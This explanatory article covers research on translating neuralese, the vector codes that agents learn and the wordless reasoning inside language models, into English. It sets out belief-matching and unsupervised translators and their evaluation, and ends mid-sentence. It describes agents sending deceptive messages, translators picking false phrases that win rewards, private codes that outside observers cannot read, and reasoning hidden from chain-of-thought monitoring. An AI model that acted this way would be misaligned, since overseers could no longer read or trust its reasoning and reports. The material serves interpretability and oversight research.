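# Translating machine-learned languages into human language, and how a translation can mislead

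## What it means to translate a language that machines learned

Neuralese is information that a neural network holds in vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of in human words. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Two networks trained together on a task can end up communicating well through vectors that no person can read. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, also computes in vectors before it writes any word. People who work with or check these systems therefore need translations. Every such translation has a speaker (the system whose information someone wants), a translator (the mechanism that puts the information into human language) and a listener (the person or program that reads the result).

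### Two cars at a crossing

The word "neuralese" comes from *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), as does the standard example of the problem. Two cars, each controlled by its own program, have to get through the same crossing without hitting each other, and neither can see the other. At every step, each program takes in its own view of the road and the latest message from the other car, then produces an action and a new message, which is a vector of 64 numbers. Nobody tells the programs what the numbers should stand for, and they get only a reward, a score that both cars share. Several codes would earn a good score. For example, the cars could send their exact coordinates at every step, or they could send a signal only when entering and leaving the crossing. A person looking at the vectors can't tell which code the programs have learned.

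How meaning gets into the numbers is easier to see in a busier version of the game, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, had built the year before. Up to ten cars share a junction on a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Each car sees only the block of nine cells around it, and at each step it either moves forward or brakes. A collision costs 10 points. Delay costs points too: at every step, each car on the grid costs 0.01 points times the number of steps since it arrived. A car that dawdles through a whole 40-step game thus costs about 8 points, a little less than one crash. All cars receive the same total. Inside, each car's program keeps a vector of 50 numbers, and the message it receives is the average of the other cars' vectors:

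next vector of car *j* = *f*(current vector of car *j*, average of the other cars' current vectors)

The function *f* is a small neural network that produces arbitrary numbers until training adjusts it. After a batch of games, the training algorithm works backwards from the scores to compute which small change to each adjustable number in the system would make the better-scoring actions more likely. Because the messages are also outputs of this arithmetic, the calculation runs back through them, from the car that braked to the car whose vector made it brake. After about 8.6 million games, the messages are useful.

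In the best-performing design, cars without messages crashed in 9.4% of games and cars with messages in 1.6%. Cars that could see nothing still got through 90% of games. Many of the message vectors in the full game were close to zero, a kind of silence, and the rest fell into clusters. To find out what the vectors carried, Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran the game with only two cars and recorded the messages whenever one of them braked. Each of the three clusters they probed corresponded to one car being in a specific place (or either of two places, for one cluster) and the other braking where that would avoid a crash. This is a partial translation, but it took a purpose-built experiment and covered only those three clusters.

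### Activations, chains of thought and a word that moved

An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one piece of its input. A network is a stack of layers. The first turns the input, such as a word or a view of the road, into a list of numbers; each later layer computes a new list from the one before; and the last produces a word or an action. These lists hold whatever the network has worked out so far, in a format that nobody chose. A message between agents is similar to an activation. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of such experiments, point out that a vector sent from one network to another amounts to one more activation layer in a single larger network. Reading two cars' messages is therefore closely related to reading a language model's internal states.

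A chain of thought is the text a language model writes for itself while working out an answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that one pass through the layers carries a computation only so far, so on a hard problem the model writes down an intermediate result, takes it back in as input and runs again. This repeats until the model reaches an answer or a limit on thinking time. The notes are usually in English, which happens to help with safety because people can read them, as can weaker programs that people trust more. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has said that reading them helped it catch misbehaviour while training a model. But the notes don't record everything the model computes, and they can omit important things.

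In 2017 "neuralese" was a tentative coinage for the vectors that agents pass to each other, and some researchers still use it that way. *Neural Babel*, a 2025 project, applies the word to a code that arose between networks trained on a shared task. But the word now mostly suggests a single model reasoning without words. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, traces this change through *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025. The models in that scenario gain "neuralese recurrence and memory", which lets them sustain a long train of reasoning without written notes. *What is neuralese?*, a September 2026 essay from the newsletter The Linchpin, explains that a model now writes a note in English and reads it back, whereas under the proposal it would feed a long stream of numbers back into itself. The appeal is that such a stream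 can hold far more than a sentence can, but the drawback is that nobody could read the notes any more.

By December 2026, "neuralese" referred to both reasoning and communication. Microsoft, in a safety report that Baronchelli discusses, defines it as AI reasoning or communication that humans cannot see or cannot understand. Researchers have studied both experimentally. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) cites a 2024 Meta paper, known as Coconut, in which models reasoned without turning their thoughts into words. It also cites a July 2026 study in which agents that exchanged vectors instead of text finished tasks four times faster and were up to 14.6% more accurate.

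How much commercial models reason without words is in dispute. In September 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a method that runs activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before the model writes its next word. Part of the reasoning then never appears in natural language, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the company had limited the method so that the reasoning stays legible. According to Hashim, Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation, meaning how much it can do before it has to write something down, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model that could do little in one step. If so, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning. Wordless reasoning is also a matter of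 degree. Every language model does some of its work in activations between one word and the next, and anyone who wants to know about that part needs a translator, whatever the architecture.

### Why ordinary machine translation does not carry over

A program that translates French into English learns from sentences that bilingual people have already translated. Neuralese has no such translations and, as Andreas and colleagues observe, no bilingual speakers who could write them or check the result.

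If a person and a program are put in the same situation, their messages may serve different purposes, so pairing them as translations can produce errors. Suppose that at a certain spot before the crossing, the program always sends its position, while people usually type "you go first". Pairing these messages would create a dictionary entry that translates a position as an offer to wait. Even a program restricted to English might choose a different sentence from the one a person would choose there.

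A machine-learned code and a human language may also have different vocabularies. One of the clusters at the junction corresponded to a car in either of two particular cells. English can describe that at some length, but drivers have no word for it, so a translator that has to pick from phrases drivers use will lose part of the message or add something to it. A code can also lack anything that matches the most obvious human words. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which one network looks at two photographs, perhaps a dog and a car, and sends a single symbol so that a second network can pick the right photograph. The photographs came from about 500 categories of object, but the symbols did not work like nouns for those categories. In 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni gave agents trained on this game blobs of random noise in place of the photographs, and the agents did nearly as well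 as before. The symbols probably carried some comparison between shallow visual properties of the two images. A code that compared average brightness in patches of the pictures might need as few as two symbols.

Some learned codes look more familiar. In another experiment in the survey, agents used the sequence 5261 2250 5211 for pizza, where 5261 went with food in general and 2250 with baked food. But a translator can't count on such order. Lazaridou and Baroni compare the work to linguistic fieldwork with an alien race. Nobody knows in advance where one "word" in a message stops and the next starts, or whether a symbol keeps its meaning from one context to another. In one game, the same agents used different codes for the same things depending on their role. A message may also carry plenty of information about the sender's situation that the receiver ignores, so a close match between symbols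 and situations doesn't prove that the agents are communicating.

People and programs share the world they act in. A listener can learn something about the sender's situation from either a vector or an English phrase, so we can compare what the listener could infer from each. Andreas and colleagues built their translator on that comparison. It searches for the phrase that would leave the listener with the same belief as the vector.

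### How a listener comes to believe something false

A translation is faithful when it accurately describes what the speaker's message or internal state contains. A faithful translation can still be false about the world, because the message itself may be false. Deception differs from plain error in that it causes a false belief in a listener because that belief serves some goal. This definition requires neither malice nor self-awareness. A message is deceptive, for example, if training favoured it because the false belief it produced raised the score.

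Put a person at the wheel of one of the two cars, with a small screen that shows the other car's messages in English.

In the simplest case, the speaker is the source of the falsehood. Suppose the other program's reward depends only on its own travel time. It is still four cells short of the crossing, but it sends the vector it normally sends from inside, because other cars brake when they receive it. The screen shows the correct translation, "I am in the crossing", and the person brakes for an empty road. A better translator would not help, because the English already matches the vector. If a broken sensor had produced the same vector, the person would hold the same false belief without any deception. The shared reward in the original game removes most of the incentive to deceive, since a crash or a delay lowers the reward for both cars, but the incentive exists once the speaker and the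 listener have different goals.

Translators also make mistakes. In the picture game, a translator that prints "dog" whenever a certain symbol appears may look right as long as the game uses photographs, since the symbol may well appear often when there is a dog. The reader then wrongly believes that the network has a word for dogs. This kind of mistake is hard to notice from the English alone, because "dog" is what a reader would expect.

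The remaining possibility is that someone chose the translation for its effect. Suppose the other car in the crossing example honestly reports that it is one cell short of the crossing. The translator can show either "I am near the crossing" or "I am in the crossing". In past games, people who read "near" sometimes tried to slip through first and crashed, while people who read "in" always braked. A translator whose score depends only on avoiding collisions will learn to show "in". The speaker's message was true and the translator did what its score rewards, but the person brakes because they now believe something false. By the definition above, that is deception, even though it is for the driver's own good. Choosing for effect doesn't always lead to deception, since the most useful phrase is often also the true one. But Andreas and colleagues wrote that a translator aiming at the right action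 might have to "lie".

So a translator has two jobs, to help the person act well and to give the person true beliefs. Andreas and colleagues ask that a user be able both to infer correctly what the system believes and to work with it successfully. Doing one job doesn't guarantee the other. Showing all 64 numbers of the message on the screen would be accurate but useless to anyone approaching a junction. A false "in" may make the driver brake safely, but the driver then looks up and sees that the crossing is empty. The driver would naturally conclude that the other car reports its position wrongly, and may well ignore the next message, which could be important.

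## The 2017 translator from agent messages to English

Andreas and colleagues had no bilingual speakers to learn from, but they had a game that both programs and people could play. Pairs of programs played it by exchanging vectors, and pairs of people played it in English. The translator needs a policy for each group, which describes how likely a player is to send each message in each situation, and how likely the player is to take each action after seeing the road and reading a message. Comparing the "robot policy" with the "human policy" gives one dictionary from vectors to English phrases and another from phrases to vectors.

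The human policy is a small neural network trained on transcripts to predict which words people use in which situations. An agent's own program already determines how likely it is to send each vector, but the program has a memory, so its message can depend on what happened several steps ago. To simplify the calculation, Andreas and colleagues trained another network to imitate the agent's messages from the agent's current view alone. The translator uses this network in place of the agent, so it treats any information a vector carries about earlier steps as noise.

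### From a message to a belief

In this method, the meaning of a message is the listener belief it produces, that is, the probabilities a listener gives to the speaker's possible situations after reading it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, supplies the numbers:

belief in situation *x* after message *z* = P(*z* | *x*) × P(*x*) ÷ (the same product, added up over all possible situations)

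Here P(*x*) is how likely situation *x* was before the message, given what the listener can see, and P(*z* | *x*) is how likely the speaker is to send *z* in that situation.

In an invented example, the other car has a 50% chance of being short of the crossing, 25% of being inside it and 25% of being past it. Its program sends a certain vector 80% of the time when the car is inside the crossing and 10% of the time elsewhere. Multiplying the chance of each position by the chance of the vector being sent from it gives 0.05, 0.20 and 0.025. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.275, gives beliefs of 18%, 73% and 9%.

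The same calculation works for English. Suppose people type "in the intersection" 20% of the time when they are inside it and 2% of the time elsewhere, and type "OK" 40% of the time wherever they are.

| Where the other car is | Before any message | After the vector | After "in the intersection" | After "OK" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of the crossing | 50% | 18% | 15% | 50% |
| Inside it | 25% | 73% | 77% | 25% |
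| Past it | 25% | 9% | 8% | 25% |
| Distance from the vector's belief (KL) | | 0 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The calculation assumes that the listener knows exactly how often the speaker sends each message in each situation. Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that neither people nor programs generally calculate this way, but they cite earlier work that successfully modelled both as Bayesian reasoners.

This translation method gives some protection against a dishonest speaker because the belief depends on how the speaker actually uses a vector. If a car regularly sent its "inside" vector from four cells away, the robot policy would include that habit, the belief would shift towards "short of the crossing", and a different phrase would become the best match. An occasional bluff would barely change the probabilities, so the translator would still render it as "in the intersection".

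### Scoring the candidate phrases

The bottom row of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = sum over situations of (belief after the vector) × log (belief after the vector ÷ belief after the phrase)

The score measures how much worse, on average, a listener who relied on the phrase would predict the speaker's situation than a listener who understood the vector. It is zero only when the two beliefs are identical. False certainty raises the score sharply. In this example, a phrase that left the listener 98% sure that the car was inside, with 1% for each alternative, would score 0.51, slightly worse than "OK", which tells the listener nothing.

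A phrase might match a vector well from one listener's position and badly from another's. The full score, which Andreas and colleagues call *q*, is therefore an expected KL divergence, an average over the contexts in which both messages are likely:

*q*(vector, phrase) = E [ KL(belief after the vector ‖ belief after the phrase) | vector, phrase ]

The best translation is the phrase with the lowest *q*. Computing this exactly would mean adding up over every possible pair of views, which is rarely practical, so the translator estimates it by sampling:

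1. Draw a number of situations from the game at random, each with a view for the speaker and a view for the listener.
2. For each one, keep the listener's view fixed and draw other situations that the speaker could be in. These are the "distractors".
3. Over the speaker's real situation and the distractors, compute one belief from the vector, using the robot policy, and one from the phrase, using the human policy.
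4. Compute the KL divergence between the two beliefs.
5. Average the results, giving more weight to situations in which the agent would probably send this vector and a person would probably use this phrase.
6. Do the same for every phrase on the list, and print the one with the lowest average.

Even if every phrase on the list is a poor match, this search returns the least bad one, and the user gets no sign that it fits poorly.

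Andreas and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified game, a rational listener loses only a limited amount of reward when the translator matches beliefs instead of behaviour.

### Why the most common phrase is often wrong

A more conventional system would choose the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends the vector. In the invented example that phrase is "OK", which a person would type 40% of the time, compared with about 15% for "in the intersection". Andreas and colleagues illustrated the problem in their conference talk with "not sure" and "dunno", which people say in so many situations that they turn up alongside almost any message without conveying its meaning. Belief matching avoids this problem because it depends on how much *more* often people use a phrase in one situation than in another.

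The second proposition in the 2017 paper builds on this. People playing the same game don't all use the same strategy. Some drivers might report where they are on the map, while others report where they are relative to something else. In a colour game, some people might describe how light the target is and others its hue. Suppose that each group has its own phrases, and that only one group's phrases produce exactly the same beliefs as the agent's vectors (*q* = 0). Then belief matching translates every vector into that group's phrases, even if the group is tiny. Choosing the most common phrase would instead give the majority's wording, regardless of the agent's strategy.

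Someone trying to find out how an agent works could use the translation to learn which human strategy the agent's resembles, and plan around that. But the guarantee holds only if a human strategy exactly matches the agent's. Also, the candidate phrases for the driving game included only messages that players had sent more than three times, so a strategy used by one or two unusual drivers could easily have dropped out before the search began.

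### Colours, birds and cars in fog

Andreas and colleagues tried the translator on three games. In two of them, both players see the same pair of colours or the same pair of bird photographs, and the speaker has to tell the listener which one is the target. The English for these two games came from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. The third was the driving game, which paid online workers played in pairs. They were told that they were driving in thick fog and that there was another car they could not see. The roads followed one of five layouts on an eight-by-eight grid. Each player had to send at least one message, and messages could be one to three words long. The workers played 382 games and exchanged more than 2,000 messages, and the researchers kept 100 of the games for testing.

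Andreas and colleagues measured belief by giving a listener a translated message and two possible situations. The listener had to pick the situation the message came from. In the colour and bird games, this task is the game itself. They compared belief matching with a random phrase and with "direct" translation, which picks the most common phrase. The last column below shows how well the same listener did with a speaker of its own language.

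| Game and direction | Random phrase | Direct | Belief matching | Own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to English | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours, English to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds, agent to English | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds, English to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving, agent to English | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Driving, English to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

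Belief matching had the best translation score in every row. For colours, the English-speaking listener did slightly better with translated vectors than with descriptions written by people. Andreas and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had found a better strategy than the people in the dataset, and that translation preserved it. The improvement in the driving game was small. A listener reading translated vectors picked the right situation 57% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and direct translation scored below 50%.

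For one colour message, the translator's five best candidates were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple"; for another, they were "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown". The translator could only use single words here, so "hot" presumably came from "hot pink". For one bird message, the translations included "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown"; for another, they included "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". Andreas and colleagues infer from these lists that the agent distinguishes birds by coarse features such as size and colour. The phrase "black crown" could score well simply because large, dark birds often have black crowns, so someone who saw only that phrase might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the agent looks at the crowns of birds' heads.

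The researchers also measured behaviour, by letting an agent drive alongside a human whose English it received as vectors. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with direct translation and 1.35 with random translation. Two agents sharing a language earned 1.93, so belief matching closed about a third of the gap between random translation and a shared language. The share of games completed varied even less. It was 67% with either belief matching or direct translation, 64% with random translation and 71% for two agents. Evidently the players could often finish without understanding each other, so the driving game is a rather insensitive test of translation.

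These results are limited evidence about human readers, because the listener in the "agent to English" rows was a simple program that scored how well a set of words fitted a situation. It agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% of the time on birds and driving. That is decent for a stand-in, but with only two options, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The program's 23% disagreement with people in the driving game is also much larger than the seven-point gap between belief matching and chance.

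In each behaviour test, the human driver was a recording of one person's moves and messages from an old game, which the computer replayed regardless of what the agent did or sent. This tests the translation from English into vectors and whether the agent can adapt to a human partner. No person in the experiment responded to an English translation of the agent's messages. Experiments with live human teammates came later.

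The translator could also choose only from a fixed list: the driving messages that passed the cut-off, colour words that appeared at least five times, or the 50 most frequent two-word bird phrases. Andreas and colleagues left composing new phrases to future work.

### Translating from text alone

Belief matching needs people who have played the agents' game and a record of the situations they were in. For many machine codes, no such people exist. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to do without them by using unsupervised neural machine translation, a technique developed for human languages that learns from separate collections of text in each language, without being told which sentences correspond. They call this the first attempt to translate an agent code without paired data, and count the 2017 translator among the methods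 that used pairs. The 2017 translator did use pairs, but they linked messages to situations, not agent messages to English ones.

Levy and colleagues' agents played a picture game. The sender looks at a photograph and sends six symbols from a set of 64, followed by an end marker, and the receiver has to find the photograph among ten. The photographs came from a public collection of about 117,000, each with five captions written by people. The agents never saw the captions. After the games, the researchers had a large file of messages and a large file of captions. The translator then learned in three stages:

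1. It trained on English until it could produce fluent English text.
2. It trained on the agents' messages as well, so that both languages shared one internal representation.
3. It practised repairing and translating. For repair, the program had to restore a sentence after some of its words had changed places or gone missing. For translation, it turned an English caption into agent code as best it could, then had to recover the original caption from that code. It did the same starting from agent messages.

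The round trip in the third stage replaces a bilingual teacher. At first the translations are terrible, but each direction provides practice material for the other, and both improve. The English is also fluent, because the program has always practised on real English sentences.

Levy and colleagues varied how the nine wrong pictures were chosen, expecting harder games to produce richer codes that were easier to translate. They scored each translation against the captions of the picture the sender had seen. BLEU measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate program computes the CLIP score, which measures how well a text fits an image.

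| Game | The nine wrong pictures | Receiver correct | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anything in the collection | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category | One from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory | Same broad group, such as a cow for a giraffe | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category | Same category, such as other giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
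| Untrained agents | | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

The near-zero BLEU score for untrained agents shows that the translator wasn't printing plausible captions regardless of the input. The trained agents' messages carried some information about the pictures, and some of it reached the English. The human captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so even the best game closed less than a third of the gap between untrained agents and people. The expectation about harder games was also wrong. The Supercategory game produced the most varied messages and the worst translations.

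When Levy and colleagues trained agents on the same game from different random starting points, the translations succeeded and failed on different pictures, with almost no correlation between runs. Each pair of agents had apparently developed its own code, which limits the use of any one translator.

### Fluent sentences and what the messages contained

The published examples come from the thousand best-scoring translations, and many are very close to the captions. One message became "Two men are playing a video game together", which matches a human caption word for word. Even these translations contain invented details. A picture of a table with a laptop and a second monitor became "A table with a laptop and a mouse". A dog on a bed with a stuffed animal became a child, and a red and white bus became blue and white. Levy and colleagues suggest that the program adds details like the mouse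 because it has learned how long a caption usually is.

The captions can expose such errors, but they are an imperfect standard for a translation because they describe the picture, not the message. Suppose a message means only "something on a bed" and the translator guesses a dog. If the picture does show a dog, the guess raises the score, even though adding a dog to the message is an error by the definition of a faithful translation.

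This problem looks most serious in the Category game, where the nine wrong pictures share a category with the target. If the category is sheep, all ten pictures contain sheep, so the word "sheep" doesn't help the receiver. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents instead used low-level features, such as camera angle, background and object size. A faithful translation would then be something like "small shapes, plain background", but the translator printed "A herd of sheep grazing on a lush green field". It may have learned that messages sent for green backgrounds tend to go with captions about grazing animals.

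The messages were also much more repetitive than the English translations suggest. In the Category game, the agents had already sent more than 99% of the test messages during training. Judging by the reported entropy, a measure of how varied the messages were, the code was about as varied as a list of fewer than a thousand equally common messages. One message, in which every symbol but the last was the same, was translated as "A man riding a skateboard down a street". It seems unlikely that the message conveyed all three of those details, the man, the skateboard and the street.

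Levy and colleagues also trained the method on Chinese captions to see how it handled a known language. It scored 5.65 on BLEU, lower than on the agent codes, though it had far fewer Chinese captions to learn from. It translated a caption about two zebras strolling on grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field". The English is fluent, and anyone who reads Chinese can see the mistake, but nobody could spot such a mistake in the translation of an agent code without the picture.

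The round trip used in training doesn't reliably catch this kind of mistake either. If a program consistently turns "zebra" into "elephant" and then "elephant" back into "zebra", every sentence comes back unchanged. Only the way the words fit together across many sentences can reveal the swap.

### When text alone could be enough

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which such evidence is sufficient. Its motivating example is sperm whale communication, but the mathematics applies to any unknown language. The translator it describes considers many possible translation rules and keeps the one whose English output a language model rates most plausible overall.

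A small puzzle shows why translation can work without a dictionary. It has three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and four English ones: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (a kind of small crustacean). "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" is the only Welsh word that appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does, so they should match. "Eog" also appears with "siarc", so it should be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog". These translations are roughly correct.

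Goldwasser and colleagues turn the puzzle into a model in which each language describes a network of facts about which things are related. They prove that, with at least 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most some constant times

log *n* / (α² *d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of things English can name, *r* the number the unknown language can name, and *m* the number of sentences collected. The average number of facts about each thing, *d*, roughly measures how complex the language is. The common ground between the two languages, α, runs from 0 (the facts are unrelated) to 1 (they agree completely).

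Collecting more sentences shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. If the things in a language have too few relations to tell them apart, no amount of text will be enough to work out which is which. A richer language can make up for limited common ground, but if α is halved, *d* must be four times as large to keep the first term the same. A second model, which assumes no grammar, gives a similar result. There the useful common ground consists of things that no speaker of either language would ever say, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error is small if the translation rule is simple compared with the language.

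Goldwasser and colleagues tested these results only on tiny artificial languages. In the network experiment, one language had nine things to name and the other had ten. The proofs show that enough information exists to find a good translator, but not that a computer could find one in reasonable time.

Agent codes look like poor candidates by this standard. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) points out that agents develop their codes for efficiency and compression, without regard for human readers. A code of a few hundred stock messages, each sent once about one picture, gives a translator few relations to work with. Levy and colleagues' most varied code was the hardest to translate, which doesn't obviously fit the theory. But *d* measures a web of facts rather than variety, and overlap with captions doesn't guarantee a correct translation.

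The theory also assumes that the correct translation is plausible according to the language model. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid, fluent in both English and sperm whale, who sometimes has to write "(something about echolocation)". A translator that has learned its English style from photo captions will hardly ever produce a similar placeholder. If the agents were really comparing backgrounds and camera angles, the method would favour a sentence about sheep over the correct translation, because the correct one would look less plausible.

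### Ways to check a translation

When only text is available, one way to judge a translator is by whether its output makes sense. Goldwasser and colleagues say that millions of fluent and mutually consistent translations would be a good sign. As an example of how errors might surface, they describe a translator that replaces "reef" with "ocean basin" and so will sooner or later put sea turtles at the bottom of the deep ocean, where none live. But they recognise that two beings could talk through a wrong translator and both find the conversation natural.

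*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the English translation. A program translates a conversation turn by turn, without seeing the other turns, and the tester checks how often the result makes more sense in its original order than when shuffled. A translator that invents plausible sentences one at a time should fail, because its inventions won't follow from one another. On human languages with little available text, and on constructed languages, the test's results agreed closely with scores based on reference translations. The test could suit the driving game, whose messages form a sequence, but it can't be used on Levy and colleagues' picture game, where each message stands alone. A translator that is consistently wrong might still pass.

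The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the same difficulty to make a broader point in an essay, *unsupervised translation as a safety problem*. In his example, a language model has read a great deal of English and Klingon, but no translations between them. It may understand both languages, but a person who doesn't know Klingon can't tell which of two English explanations of a Klingon sentence is better, and so can't train the model to give the better one. If one explanation says that "qapla" means "great success" and the other "minor success", each passage containing the word gives only a little evidence about which is right. Christiano tentatively suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps a person predict the next word of the Klingon text. A commenter pointed out that the model could pass this test by giving away the next word, or by inventing a story that happened to lead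 to it.

Levy and colleagues propose, for future work, translating a message into English and back, then testing how well the original receiver does with the result. This would show how much information survives the round trip, but not whether the English is correct. If the translator swapped "zebra" and "elephant" in both directions, the receiver could still do just as well.

Good results can completely hide such a private arrangement, as an experiment with very simple agents shows. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), two agents took turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or green light and sent a signal. The receiver, in a separate room, opened or closed a switch. Both got the same reward, but neither saw what the other saw or did. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs earned the maximum reward, but in about 40% of the 1,000 runs the two agents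 used the signals in opposite ways. For example, agent A sent "ba" when the light was red, while agent B sent it when the light was green. Each had learned the right response to the other's usage, so they never made a mistake. Anyone who looked only at the rewards would conclude that "ba" had one shared meaning.

When a third agent joined after the first 10,000 rounds, average reward fell, and after 10,000 more it had recovered to only 80% of the maximum. The runs that failed to recover were mainly those where the original pair had opposite usages, since a newcomer can't tell what "ba" means without knowing who sent it. When three agents all played with one another from the start, they almost always developed shared meanings, and a fourth could join without lasting trouble.

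For a translator, the third agent can be an English reader who had no part in the training. This reader takes "elephant" to mean elephant, and so will pick the wrong picture if the agents were looking at zebras. This is essentially the 2017 state-guessing test with a person in place of the model listener, and someone still has to know what situation the speaker was in. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026), which offers an algorithm for extracting recurring patterns from agents' messages, notes that researchers have not yet extensively studied how to interpret such messages.

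## When the helpful translation is the false one

The 2017 translator compares only beliefs, not what the listener will do next. Andreas and colleagues also considered behaviour-matching translation, which chooses the human phrase that has the same effect on the listener's actions as the original message. The two rules usually give the same translation, but the 2017 paper describes a game, small enough to work out by hand, that shows how much they can differ.

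### Three shapes and two levers

A speaker sees a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon, each equally likely, and sends one message to a listener who can't see the shape. The listener then has to pull the lever marked "large" or the one marked "small", depending on the shape's size. The team scores 1 for the right lever and 0 for the wrong one. The speaker's language has a name for each shape, but the listener's has only two words, "few" for shapes with few sides and "many" for shapes with many.

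Two players who both use the names always win, but two who both use "few" and "many" win at most two rounds in three. "Few" can only mean the triangle, so the listener pulls "large". "Many" could mean the hexagon or the octagon, which need different levers, so whichever lever the listener pulls will be wrong for one of them.

Now put a translator between a speaker who uses the names and a listener who knows only the two words. The speaker sends "hexagon". Anyone who understood the name would be certain of the shape, while "many" leaves the listener split evenly between the hexagon and the octagon. The KL divergence between the two beliefs is

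KL("hexagon" ‖ "many") = 1 × ln(1 ÷ ½) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

"Few" would make the listener certain that the shape is a triangle, so the true shape would get a probability of zero and the divergence would be infinite. Even if people called a hexagon "few" by mistake one time in a hundred, the divergence would still be about 4.6. Belief matching therefore selects "many", and the team wins two rounds in three.

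Behaviour matching chooses "few", because only that word guarantees the listener will pull "large". The team can win every round, but whenever the shape is a hexagon, the listener is certain it is a triangle. Andreas and colleagues call this "a maximally inaccurate listener belief".

Winning all three rounds also takes some luck at first. When the shape is an octagon, the translator shows "many", but a listener new to the translator thinks the shape could also be a hexagon and so has no reason to prefer either lever. The team wins every round if the listener happens to pull "small", and five rounds in six on average if the listener tosses a coin.

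### After the listener learns the habit

A listener who plays many rounds and sees the shape after each one will notice that "few" comes up as often for hexagons as for triangles, and that "many" comes up only for octagons.

| Shape | Right lever | Belief matching shows | Behaviour matching shows | A new listener then believes | A practised listener then believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large triangle | Large | "few" | "few" | Triangle | Triangle or hexagon, 50% each |
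| Large hexagon | Large | "many" | "few" | Triangle | Triangle or hexagon, 50% each |
| Small octagon | Small | "many" | "many" | Hexagon or octagon, 50% each | Octagon |

The last two columns describe listeners who use the behaviour-matching translator. The translator is unchanged, but the practised listener has learned to read "few" as "large" and "many" as "small". On seeing "few" for a hexagon, this listener gives the hexagon a probability of 50%, so the divergence is ln 2, the same as when a new listener saw the correct translation, "many".

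The practised code carries as much information as the honest one, since each identifies one shape exactly and groups the other two together. But the two shapes grouped by the practised code need the same lever, whereas those grouped by the honest code need different levers. The listener's language had no word for size, and behaviour matching solved this problem by reusing a word that meant something else.

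Whether "few" is still a falsehood depends on which of three tests from *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) one applies. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning is false, however the listener interprets it. It deceives if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. It does damage if another message would have led to a better decision. In the first hexagon round, "few" is a lie and it deceives, but it does no damage. With a practised listener, it is still a lie, because a hexagon doesn't have few sides in the ordinary sense, but it no longer deceives. "Many" would now deceive, because it would convince the listener that the shape was an octagon. Sobel also shows that when messages affect the outcome only through the listener's decision, players can swap all the labels and adjust how they read them without changing anyone's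 decisions. The team's results would therefore not reveal that "few" had changed its meaning.

People develop such codes too. In a study by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, *Communication in context* (2018), one player could promise another a share of $10, with no obligation to keep the promise. The second player then chose whether to play. When two players competed to be chosen, the average promise in the laboratory rose from $4.90 to $5.90, but neither the amounts they handed over nor the amounts their partners expected rose significantly. A promise of $6 under competition worked much like a promise of $5 without it. Casella and colleagues conclude that the partners did not see the shortfall as deception, because both sides knew how to read the offers. Someone who saw only the promises would think that competition had made people more generous.

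An engineer who opens the log of a lever game sees "few" for every hexagon. The engineer might conclude that the speaker can't tell hexagons from triangles, or that it looks only at size, but the English doesn't show whether either is right. The speaker's practised teammate could explain the code, but only if someone asked and the teammate had noticed learning it.

### How much belief matching can cost

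In the lever game, belief matching gives up a third of the rounds. Andreas and colleagues proved that the loss is small when the translation is close enough. Their first proposition assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the translation's score *q*, the average KL divergence between the two beliefs, is at most *D*, then

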